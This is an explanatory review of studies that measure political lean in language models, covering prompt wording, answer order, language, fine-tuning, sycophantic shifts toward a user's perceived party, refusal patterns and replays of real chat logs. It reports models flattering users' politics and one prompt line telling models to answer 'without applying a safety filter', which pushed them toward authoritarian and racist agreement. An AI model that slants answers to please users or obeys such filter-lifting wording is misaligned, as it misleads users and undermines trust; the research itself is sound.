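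The type of question may matter as much as the model. The 2026 study *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on real motions, including Dutch and Norwegian ones, under several paraphrases of the instruction. Smaller models occasionally switched their vote, but GPT-3.5, which had often contradicted itself on the PCT, remained highly stable. The models' overall political positions stayed similar under every wording. Perhaps a specific motion is less open to interpretation than a general statement about sex or authority.

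### The order of the answers

Reordering the options can change a model's answers much more than rephrasing the question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several kinds of change on four models and six sets of questions, including the PCT. Mean consistency was 0.91 after paraphrasing and 0.94 after swapping individual words, but only 0.41 after reordering the options. For three of the four models, reordering reduced consistency most on questions about opinions and values. The fourth, Qwen, was more robust.

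This is probably because a model can favour one place in the list, whichever option is there. Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo, which supported every policy when "support" was listed before "oppose" and opposed every policy when the order was reversed. They excluded the model from their comparison of base and tuned models because its answers contained no information about policy.

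Other models favour the end of the list. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, cites an earlier experiment in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than 20 times as often in last place as in first.

On the PCT, such habits can look like political views. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picked the first option would score 0.0 on the economic axis but land 4.36 points from zero on the social axis. Agreement is right-wing for nine of the economic statements and left-wing for the other nine, but the social statements are not balanced in this way.

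The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this after finding that reversing the scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging removes the apparent political position created by answer order, but it can also make a model look moderate when it isn't. Mistral Nemo's base version would score exactly in the middle because it supported every policy half of the time. Researchers should therefore also report how often a model gave the same answer in both orders.

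Larger and more recent models seem to have less of this problem. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings that covers models including Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, found that reversing the options changed the average rating by only 0.03 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Opposite shifts in different models could still cancel out in that average. In tests by Aldahoul and colleagues, 26 of 31 tuned models had a κ above 0.75 on the 2022 voter survey after the researchers shuffled the options. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.95 on that survey, scored only 0.52 when voting on bills in Congress, so a model that passes an order check on one questionnaire may fail it on another.

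### Fourteen languages

Debevc and colleagues varied many of these details at once. They gave the PCT to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with different instructions, answer labels and orders. Testing every combination would have been impractical, so they sampled 300 for each model and condition so that each language, instruction and order appeared about equally often. They calculated average scores from the probability the model assigned to each option, without drawing random answers.

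Language was among the strongest influences on scores, often shifting them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores by about as much as French or German, so the size of the shift did not simply depend on how widely a language is spoken. When the researchers told the models to adopt political personas, the personas usually kept their relative positions in every language. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same political pattern across languages, with some drift from translation and from differences in how models process each language.

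This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out real differences between the answers that speakers of different languages get. A translation can make a statement slightly stronger or weaker, which would change the score even if the model's political leaning stayed the same. The researchers also varied only the language, not the country, so they can't tell whether a model answers German-speaking users in Austria and Germany differently.

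A change of language matters to users, unlike a change of synonym. Someone who writes in Persian gets the model's Persian behaviour every day. An average over 14 languages summarises the model well but poorly predicts what that person will see, especially if the model's lean is small.

Some changes of wording give the model new instructions. One introduction in the same study told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a reply before choosing, this line moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end of the social axis, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-option scale. A score can be reliable even if such an instruction changes it, but a researcher who adds the instruction to get more answers is no longer measuring the model's ordinary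 behaviour.

### Randomness, compression and reasoning

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, but Debevc and colleagues found that this can make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%. At temperature zero it will agree every time, which looks like a firm position. If a new synonym reverses these probabilities, it will disagree every time, even though the probabilities have barely changed. At a higher temperature, both prompts would produce a mix of answers with nearly the same average. In the four largest models, lowering the temperature left total instability roughly unchanged but turned random variation into sensitivity to the prompt. Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero, so some of the contradictions they found may have come from near ties like this.

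Temperature has much less effect on the average score. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested four small open models with the ten phrases while varying temperature and two other settings that control how a model selects its next words. Only one of these settings had a statistically significant effect on PCT scores, and only in one model. The choice of phrase strongly affected economic scores but affected social scores less consistently.

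Quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, also had little effect. Debevc and colleagues compared three levels of precision and found that, in the larger models, precision had the smallest effect of all the factors studied. An open model's full-precision PCT score is therefore a reasonable guide to the score of its compressed version.

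By contrast, scores often shifted significantly after fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to adapt a model to a particular task. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned their models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and ran almost 2,700 tests. Significant shifts were about as common after neutral training as after political training, and Mistral's scores changed on both axes after training on each of the eight datasets. A person would not become more left-wing by practising how to summarise scientific papers, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures political bias. Alternatively, fine-tuning may change a model's general habits, including its political answers in ordinary text. They did not examine such text, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right. In either case, a score for a general chatbot may not apply to a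 customer-service product built on the same model.

Reasoning makes scores more consistent. Debevc and colleagues compared the Qwen models with and without their "thinking" mode, across four model sizes and six persona conditions. With thinking, social scores varied less across prompts in all 24 comparisons. The spread typically fell by 44% on the social axis and 15% on the economic axis. The average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left, so thinking did more than reduce the spread around the same position. The two modes also used different temperature settings, which may explain part of the difference.

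### What reliability can establish about use

In classical test theory, a score's correlation with another behaviour can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If reliability is 0.25, as it might be among very similar models, the correlation can't be higher than 0.5, even if the underlying disposition fully determines the behaviour. For a group as varied as the seven models Sakhawat and colleagues studied, the limit is close to 1. If PCT scores fail to predict slant across such a group, sensitivity to synonyms is unlikely to be the reason.

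A test can predict poorly even when the limit is high. A model that answered "strongly disagree" to everything would pass every paraphrase test, and would pass a test of answer order if it kept choosing that label wherever it appeared. Its score would be perfectly reliable, but we couldn't use it to predict how the model explains tax policy. As noted earlier, the stable scores that Sakhawat and colleagues reported also had no significant link to errors in labelling news articles.

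The checks in this section also cover only a small part of the variation in real use. Swapping "opinion" for "view" leaves the statement, the answer options and the requirement to choose unchanged. A user who is worried about rent may ask what rent control does, whether their landlord is greedy or how to write to the council. A model that gives the same PCT answer under ten paraphrases could still slant its replies to these three requests differently.

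Low reliability is sometimes more informative about use than high reliability. If a model changes sides when a single word changes, two users who word the same question differently may get opposite answers, and no single score can describe what both see. Researchers can show this variation by reporting the range of scores across wordings, orders and languages alongside the average. If a new model averages −3 with a range from −2 to −4, they can safely report that it leans left on the test, but not that it leans further left than a rival at −2.5.

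## Changes with who seems to be asking

People who ask a chatbot about rent control often reveal something about themselves, perhaps by mentioning a union, a church or a flat they let out. These details might change the answer, though replacing a word in the question with a synonym shouldn't. *Accommodation*, also called sycophancy, is a shift in the model's answer towards the views it attributes to the user. Tuning probably encourages this, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them.

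People also adjust their answers depending on who seems to be asking, which survey researchers call interviewer effects. In a well-known American case, Black respondents' answers to questions about race varied with the race of the interviewer. A chatbot taking the PCT has no interviewer, but its answers may still depend on what the prompt suggests about the person asking.

### An experiment that changed only the asker

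In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel first gave their six models the PCT and two sets of Pew questions without any introduction, which produced the left lean described earlier. They then repeated the PCT, 25 typology questions and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, adding a line about the asker but keeping the questions and answer options the same. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced this with "progressive Democrat". Other versions described the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, or as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

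For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel calculated whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers or to Republicans'. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For $K$ ordered options it is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{group}}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or earlier in the list. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they sit at opposite ends. In the main experiment each model answered each question once per introduction, so its answer falls entirely on one option. An invented question shows how this works:

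| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' answers | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans' answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Distance to Democrats if the model picks this | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Distance to Republicans if the model picks this | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

A model whose answer moves one step from "support" to "oppose" switches from the Democrats' side to the Republicans', but a move one step the other way, to "strongly support", brings it no closer to Democrats.

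Without an introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the 500 questions. When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, this share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. On the PCT, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre. The progressive introduction raised the share of answers closer to Democrats' to 85–93%. The university researcher introduction changed the share by at most five points, so the models were not simply reacting to being given an introduction. The two think tank introductions had the same kind of effect as the party labels, but weaker.

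Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the leftward shift in distance was so close to zero that it disappeared when they averaged four runs. The measure can also miss movement to the left, as the invented question shows. The contrast is smaller when counted in questions that changed sides, at 28–62 points for the conservative and 10–17 for the progressive. But every model moved further for the conservative.

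In a follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions, the models first had to say which option the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, they named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models accommodate an imagined auditor who expects left-wing answers.

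### Accommodation, a ceiling or a real lean

A ceiling effect could explain why the progressive introduction had so little influence. If a model's answers already match Democrats' on three quarters of the questions, they have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that accommodation explains the differences between models better than a fixed ideology does. The models that leaned furthest left without an introduction moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), whereas they expected a model with firm left-wing views to resist more. However, the same pattern would appear if the models had real leans of different sizes and the conservative introduction brought them all to roughly the same place, because those that started further left would have to move further. The shift is also calculated from the starting position, so random error in that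 position creates some correlation by itself. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The supplementary tests give more support to a real lean. In these, the asker was introduced as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a survey that came in the mail. Compared with no introduction, these changed the average distance to Democrats by at most 0.035, while introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47 on the same questions. If the left lean came mainly from treating the asker as a left-wing academic, the retiree introduction should have weakened it much more. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since the ordinary American introduction moved its answers about a fifth of the way towards those it gave the conservative.

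When the models described the unnamed asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle, which fits poorly with an auditor who wants Democratic answers. Perhaps a model tends to give its own answer when guessing what the asker wants to hear, in which case the 75% results from the lean and can't explain it.

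The introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, because it can be read as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, much like the role-play that Motoki and colleagues used on purpose. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions probably explains part of the shift. The line about a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation doesn't have this ambiguity and also moved answers to the right, so some accommodation is real. It is unclear how much of the 28–62 points accommodation explains.

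The left lean therefore seems real for askers with no obvious politics, but it disappears on these questions when the asker is openly conservative. All of this evidence comes from models picking a letter in a questionnaire, however, so it has the same problem as other forced-choice tests in predicting ordinary use.

### Labels, opinions and vocabulary

Many users never state their party, but their wording can reveal it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open models changed sides in 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice, compared with 9.8% in free text. For three closed models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. The free-text rate for the open models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored the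 answers, so the difference between formats may be smaller than it looks.

They also added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions. Stating the user's ideology shifted the answers of every model they could analyse, in both directions. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the biographies and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers excluded it from this analysis.

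In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of users' political identity and stated opinions separately. They asked 13 models for a short commentary on a news item, such as one about stricter air quality rules. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine political groups. In others, the user gave a left- or right-wing opinion about the news without any description. Three language models scored the commentaries from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

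All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's group, even though the user had given no opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models most affected were different. Llama 3.3 70B, which was among the least affected by group descriptions, was the most affected by opinions, while Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, those more affected by group descriptions tended to move less towards stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). A researcher who tests only labels like "conservative Republican" could therefore be badly wrong about which model will agree with a user who argues for lower taxes without giving a label.

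These commentaries are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but the prompt still told the model to give an opinion. Fu and colleagues also had people score 100 responses, and the human ratings agreed only moderately with the language models' ratings, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The experiment does show that accommodation isn't limited to multiple choice and can go clearly in both directions.

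### When the system may decline

In Timoneda's scripted conversations, simulated users reveal a view before they ask their question. This format gives the model more freedom because it can discuss a topic at length without taking a side. For abortion, two language models scored every answer that took a position, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

Timoneda treats refusal as a result in its own right and classifies systems by two things, engagement (whom they answer) and stance (what position they take). The combinations give five types:

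| Type | Whom it answers | Does its position depend on the user? | Systems on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes | GPT-5.5 |
| Fixed position | Most users | No | None |
| Selective abstainer | Some groups much more than others | It may or may not | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes | Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 |
| Abstainer | Few users or none | No | Gemma 4 |

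GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time. Its average score was 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.40 with the most liberal users, and 4.82 with the most conservative. It moved about 1.6 points for liberal users and 2.0 for conservative users, which is far more symmetrical than the questionnaire shifts. The result covers only one topic and a newer model, but it suggests that strong asymmetry isn't a general feature of accommodation.

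DeepSeek refused 76% of the time, but its average position ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user. Grok refused 85% of the time and ranged from 0.07 to 4.05, so even its most liberal average was slightly on the restrictive side. Mistral refused 78% of the time and stayed on the liberal side with every user.

Claude answered mainly when the user was strongly conservative. Its answers varied and were too few to establish whether its position changes with the user. But Claude treats people who press equally hard for an answer differently depending on their politics, which is a political difference even if every answer is moderate.

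Scoring each refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, is a common shortcut, but it hides this difference. It makes every system except GPT-5.5 look roughly balanced on abortion. Claude and DeepSeek then both look much like Gemma, even though DeepSeek's rare answers range from one end of the scale almost to the other.

The same shortcut would have hidden a change in Grok. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

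A chatbot that refuses a direct question may still have given the user one-sided replies earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek declined most direct questions after it had largely agreed with the user in passing. Its replies to the last remark before the question averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones.

A system's type can change with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone, while DeepSeek answered most users and accommodated them. On climate change, four systems gave almost identical answers to people who accepted the science and people who doubted it. Grok played down the problem for doubters, and Gemma refused to take a position with them about half the time.

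### Arguing instead of asking

Some users want to argue a case and never ask for the chatbot's opinion. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, developed a method for distinguishing a chatbot's stable positions from shifts to suit the user in such conversations. For each claim, such as "abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil", a language model plays an undecided user, a supporter and an opponent in separate conversations. After five turns, another language model classifies the assistant's last reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing.

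If the assistant agrees with the claim in all three conversations, it has a stable position. If it agrees with the claim when talking to the supporter but disagrees with it when talking to the opponent, the method counts this as sycophancy, whatever the assistant told the undecided user. Nogueira and colleagues ran each set of conversations in a direct version, where the user keeps asking for the assistant's opinion, and an indirect version, where the user is not allowed to ask for it and instead argues with increasing force.

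Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. They describe this as two to three times as much, which is true of some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick (34% to 95%), but not of the medians. Claude Opus 4.6 kept a stable position on 55% of topics in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on fewer than 10% in either version, often pushing back instead.

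Individual results are noisy. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with the same settings, 21% received a different classification. The simulated users are also more persistent than many real ones, and in the indirect version a reply that concedes the user's arguments can count as agreement even if the assistant never endorses a policy. Conceding a good argument isn't necessarily a fault, but the politics of an assistant that concedes to both sides in separate conversations are hard to measure, because its answer to a direct question is a poor predictor of what it will tell a user who argues.

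Accommodation doesn't explain everything in such debates. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. Simulated users of different political orientations defended both sides of each PCT statement. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it is state overreach.

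After five turns, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments for progressive positions 80.1% of the time and radical-right users' arguments for the same positions 45.9% of the time. For conservative positions, the figures were 37.0% and 10.8%. A model that agreed with whoever was talking would not show such large gaps. The user's politics appeared only in the arguments, so the models may have been rejecting the reasoning rather than the person. Either way, the models accommodated users much more readily when they argued from the left, which is further evidence that the models have a political lean of their own.

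### ChatGPT users before the midterms

All of these users were simulated. Real users may reveal less in a single conversation, but a chatbot with memory can draw on earlier ones, even if they weren't about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B could infer people's political side from general online discussions. For the texts on which the models were most confident, their accuracy score (F1, maximum 1) was above 0.8.

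*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested this with real accounts. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension used each participant's account to ask ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

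Two language models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers used memory. Because ChatGPT varies even when nothing has changed, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ratings with memory and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those without, the effect for one question is

$$E = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}|p_i - t_j| \;-\; \frac{|p_1 - p_2| + |t_1 - t_2|}{2}$$

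On average, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. In a separate comparison, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The effect seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. But only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The analysis is preliminary, and more experiments are planned.

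A forced-choice test from the same election season produced very different results. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The forced picks may well reveal a preference, but ChatGPT almost never picked a candidate for the Princeton participants, who asked for advice without forbidding it to hedge.

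### Why the large and small shifts don't conflict

The Princeton field audit and the questionnaire study measured different changes, so the audit doesn't show that accommodation occurs only in the laboratory, and the questionnaire results don't show that the audit missed most of it. Törnberg and Schimmel compared the model's answers to a user it knew nothing about with its answers to one who had just declared a party. The Princeton researchers compared ChatGPT with and without its memory of a user, which for some accounts may have contained nothing political. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous either, since the system can often still see their name and approximate location.

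The questions also differed. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the 500 survey questions because the parties' supporters disagree about them most. A question about where two Senate candidates stand on corruption has a largely factual answer, which leaves less room to accommodate the person asking.

The two results also use different units. The percentage of questions with answers closer to Democrats' depends only on which side of a line each answer falls, so many small movements across the line can add up to a large change. An average rating measures how far answers move and includes those that didn't change. Suppose memory moves one answer in 30 by three points towards the user's party and doesn't affect the rest. The average shift is 0.1 points, which looks negligible, but one answer in 30 has become strongly partisan. The published averages can't show whether ChatGPT's memory changes a few answers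 a lot or nearly every answer slightly.

A single score has a more basic limitation as a predictor of use because it describes the answers given to only one kind of asker. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly the same PCT scores without an introduction (−1.12 and −1.07 on a scale from −2 to +2). When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, GPT-4o's score moved to −0.50 and GPT-5's to +0.47. Someone relying on the standard scores would have expected both models to give conservative users similar answers.

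Averaging over more kinds of users doesn't solve this. If half of the people asking GPT-5.5 about abortion were strongly liberal and half strongly conservative, Timoneda's figures imply an average of about 6.6. The score for a stranger, 6.79, would predict that average closely, but the liberals would see answers nearly two points above it and the conservatives nearly two points below. A useful description of the model would report its positions for each group separately, along with how often each group got an answer.

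## What logs of real conversations show

Simulated users can show how a chatbot treats liberals and conservatives who press it about abortion, but not how often real people do this. Researchers need conversation logs for that. These record what users typed and what the chatbot replied, sometimes with the date and the user's country. Researchers can count the kinds of requests in these logs to check whether users often ask for things that could reveal a chatbot's political leaning. They can also send real prompts from a log to other models and compare the answers, a method known as log replay. Some test designers instead build new prompts from logged requests, as in *IssueBench* (2025).

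### What people ask about politics

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) counted political requests in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. WildChat comes from public chatbot pages that researchers ran with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Visitors first had to agree to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat comes from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a free site where people compare models. ShareChat consists of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public through share links.

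| Collection | Period | Conversations | Share containing politics | Share of political messages that argue, give opinions or mobilise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023–July 2025 | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | April–August 2023 | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | 129,337 | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| All three | | 4,296,534 | 3.9% | 9.7% |

Zu defines politics broadly, including taxes, benefits and complaints to public agencies as well as elections, parties and wars. One user, for example, asked how to transfer social insurance from another area when the online system didn't allow it. Government services made up about 18.7% of political conversations in WildChat, about the same as policy and legislation, while elections and voting made up only 4.8%. Armstrong (2026) similarly remarks in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*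 that bureaucracy is one of the biggest reasons people turn to AI.

Across all three collections, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation. Another 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9.4% contained opinion or argument, such as a user's remark that it is hard to call JD Vance far-right because his views are mostly conservative. Such messages are uncommon even under a narrower definition of political. When Zu removed government services, document processing and help with agencies, the share of messages that argue or mobilise rose only from 9.7% to 11.6%.

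The totals depend on how many conversations each collection contains. ShareChat supplies 3% of the conversations but a fifth of the political messages, and people are probably more likely to share heated exchanges than routine ones. Opinion and argument were much rarer in WildChat, where users had no audience in mind.

A test made only of opinion questions therefore resembles at most about a tenth of the political messages in these logs. The actual share is lower, because that tenth includes users who argue their own case without asking what the chatbot thinks. The test omits the tasks in the other nine tenths, where responses can still be slanted, though translating a court ruling allows much less slant than explaining a policy or drafting a letter to a senator.

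Users revealed a position of their own in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations and about 28% of ShareChat's. In the rest, a chatbot could accommodate the user's politics only by guessing them from vocabulary, memory or other clues.

### How accurate the counts are

Zu used language models to label the messages and checked the labels against human coding of 3,000 of them. The two agreed on whether a message was political in 85% of cases. The human coding confirmed 77% of the messages that the models labelled political (the precision), and the models found 92% of the messages that the human coding labelled political (the recall). Agreement on the user's purpose was lower, at 64%, so a small difference, such as that between writing and document processing, is unreliable. The large gap between seeking information and giving opinions is probably real.

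Zu concludes that the method is more likely to include borderline messages than to miss political ones. That is true of the 3,000 test messages, but 43% of those were political, a far higher share than in the logs. The first screening step rejected 810 of the test messages, of which about nine (1.1%) were political. It rejected millions of messages in the full collections, so at a similar error rate it could have missed tens of thousands of political ones. The true share of political conversations may therefore be somewhat higher than 3.9%.

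### How the product and the date change the picture

On the social network X, users can bring Grok into a public thread by tagging it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 and found politics in 38.0% of them, about ten times the share in Zu's logs. Four in five requests were replies in an existing thread. People still mostly wanted facts. Of all prompts, political or not, 36.6% were requests for information, 17.8% were requests to verify something ("Is this true?"), and 12.5% were debate, which includes asking Grok who is right.

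Claude users seem to discuss politics much less. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data that Anthropic released in 2026, puts politics at about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation. Part of the gap between 0.5% and WildChat's 3.3% comes from different counting rules. In Anthropic's data, conversations are sorted by their main subject and taxes are a separate category, whereas Zu counts a conversation as political if at least one message is political.

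Political use also rises around elections. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports a larger rise before that year's presidential election, with election-related activity growing from under 0.5% of Claude's use to just over 1%.

Elections can also change how people talk about politics. Zu compared WildChat conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump. Among political conversations with US users, the share in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change in other countries. The increase was just as large in conversations about political subjects other than the election. A log from a politically quiet month would therefore contain too few of the conversations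 in which accommodation is most likely.

### Replaying real questions through newer models

Knowing what people ask doesn't tell us whether the answers are slanted, and Zu did not classify the chatbots' replies. Aldahoul and colleagues did so for WildChat. They wanted to know whether the political differences they had measured with bills, court cases and survey questions also appear in ordinary conversations. The replay had five steps:

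1. They took 42,300 WildChat conversations with users in the United States and had a language model pick out the political ones, of which there were 1,493.
2. They kept the 1,019 conversations with at most three turns and extracted the user's first real political question from each.
3. They sent every question to five newer models from different companies.
4. Three LLM judges, language models that assess other models' answers, read each question together with the original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answer and the five new ones. The answers were anonymous and in a different random order for each judge. The judges labelled each answer conservative, liberal or neutral.
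5. For the 883 questions with valid judgments from all three judges, the researchers used the label on which at least two agreed.

They then calculated each model's net liberal lean, which is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

| Source of the answers | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
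| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

All six sets of answers leaned liberal, though most answers in every set were neutral. Someone who asked Mistral Large 3 ten of these questions would get about three liberal answers on average, and usually no more than one conservative answer.

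Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean is "not a survey-format artifact". The replay strongly supports this because it avoids most of what critics dislike about questionnaires. Users wrote the questions, and the models had no list of options, no role to play and no instruction to take a side. If the left lean came only from making models choose, as *The Neutral Mask* suggested, liberal and conservative answers should have roughly balanced out here. They didn't, although the imbalance was small for Grok and the original GPT answers.

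The researchers add that the agreement between survey and conversation is "directional rather than issue-by-issue". For example, Mistral Large took a strongly conservative position on policing in the voter survey, but Mistral Large 3 was one of the two most liberal models on criminal justice in the replay. The two topics only partly overlap, and the model versions may differ, but someone who used the survey to predict Mistral's answers about crime could have wrongly expected them to lean conservative.

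The survey would also have poorly predicted how often users see slanted answers. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, yet 64–81% of the answers to real political questions were neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most conservative models in the survey but landed in the middle of the table above.

Aldahoul and colleagues overstate one finding when they write that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got substantially more neutral answers than any of the newer models would have given them. This is true of Mistral and Grok, but Claude and DeepSeek gave neutral answers only a little over one percentage point less often than the GPT models did. They differed from the GPT models mainly in giving fewer conservative answers and more liberal ones.

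### Grok's two extremes

Grok gave twice as many conservative answers as the original models and more than one and a half times as many liberal ones, but these largely cancelled out, so its net lean was almost the same as theirs. By topic, Grok leaned liberal on criminal justice and economic systems but conservative on surveillance (by 12.5 points) and on war and the military (by 5.7 points). A user who asked about policing and then about defence spending might get answers slanted in opposite directions, which an average near zero would hide, just as it can on the PCT.

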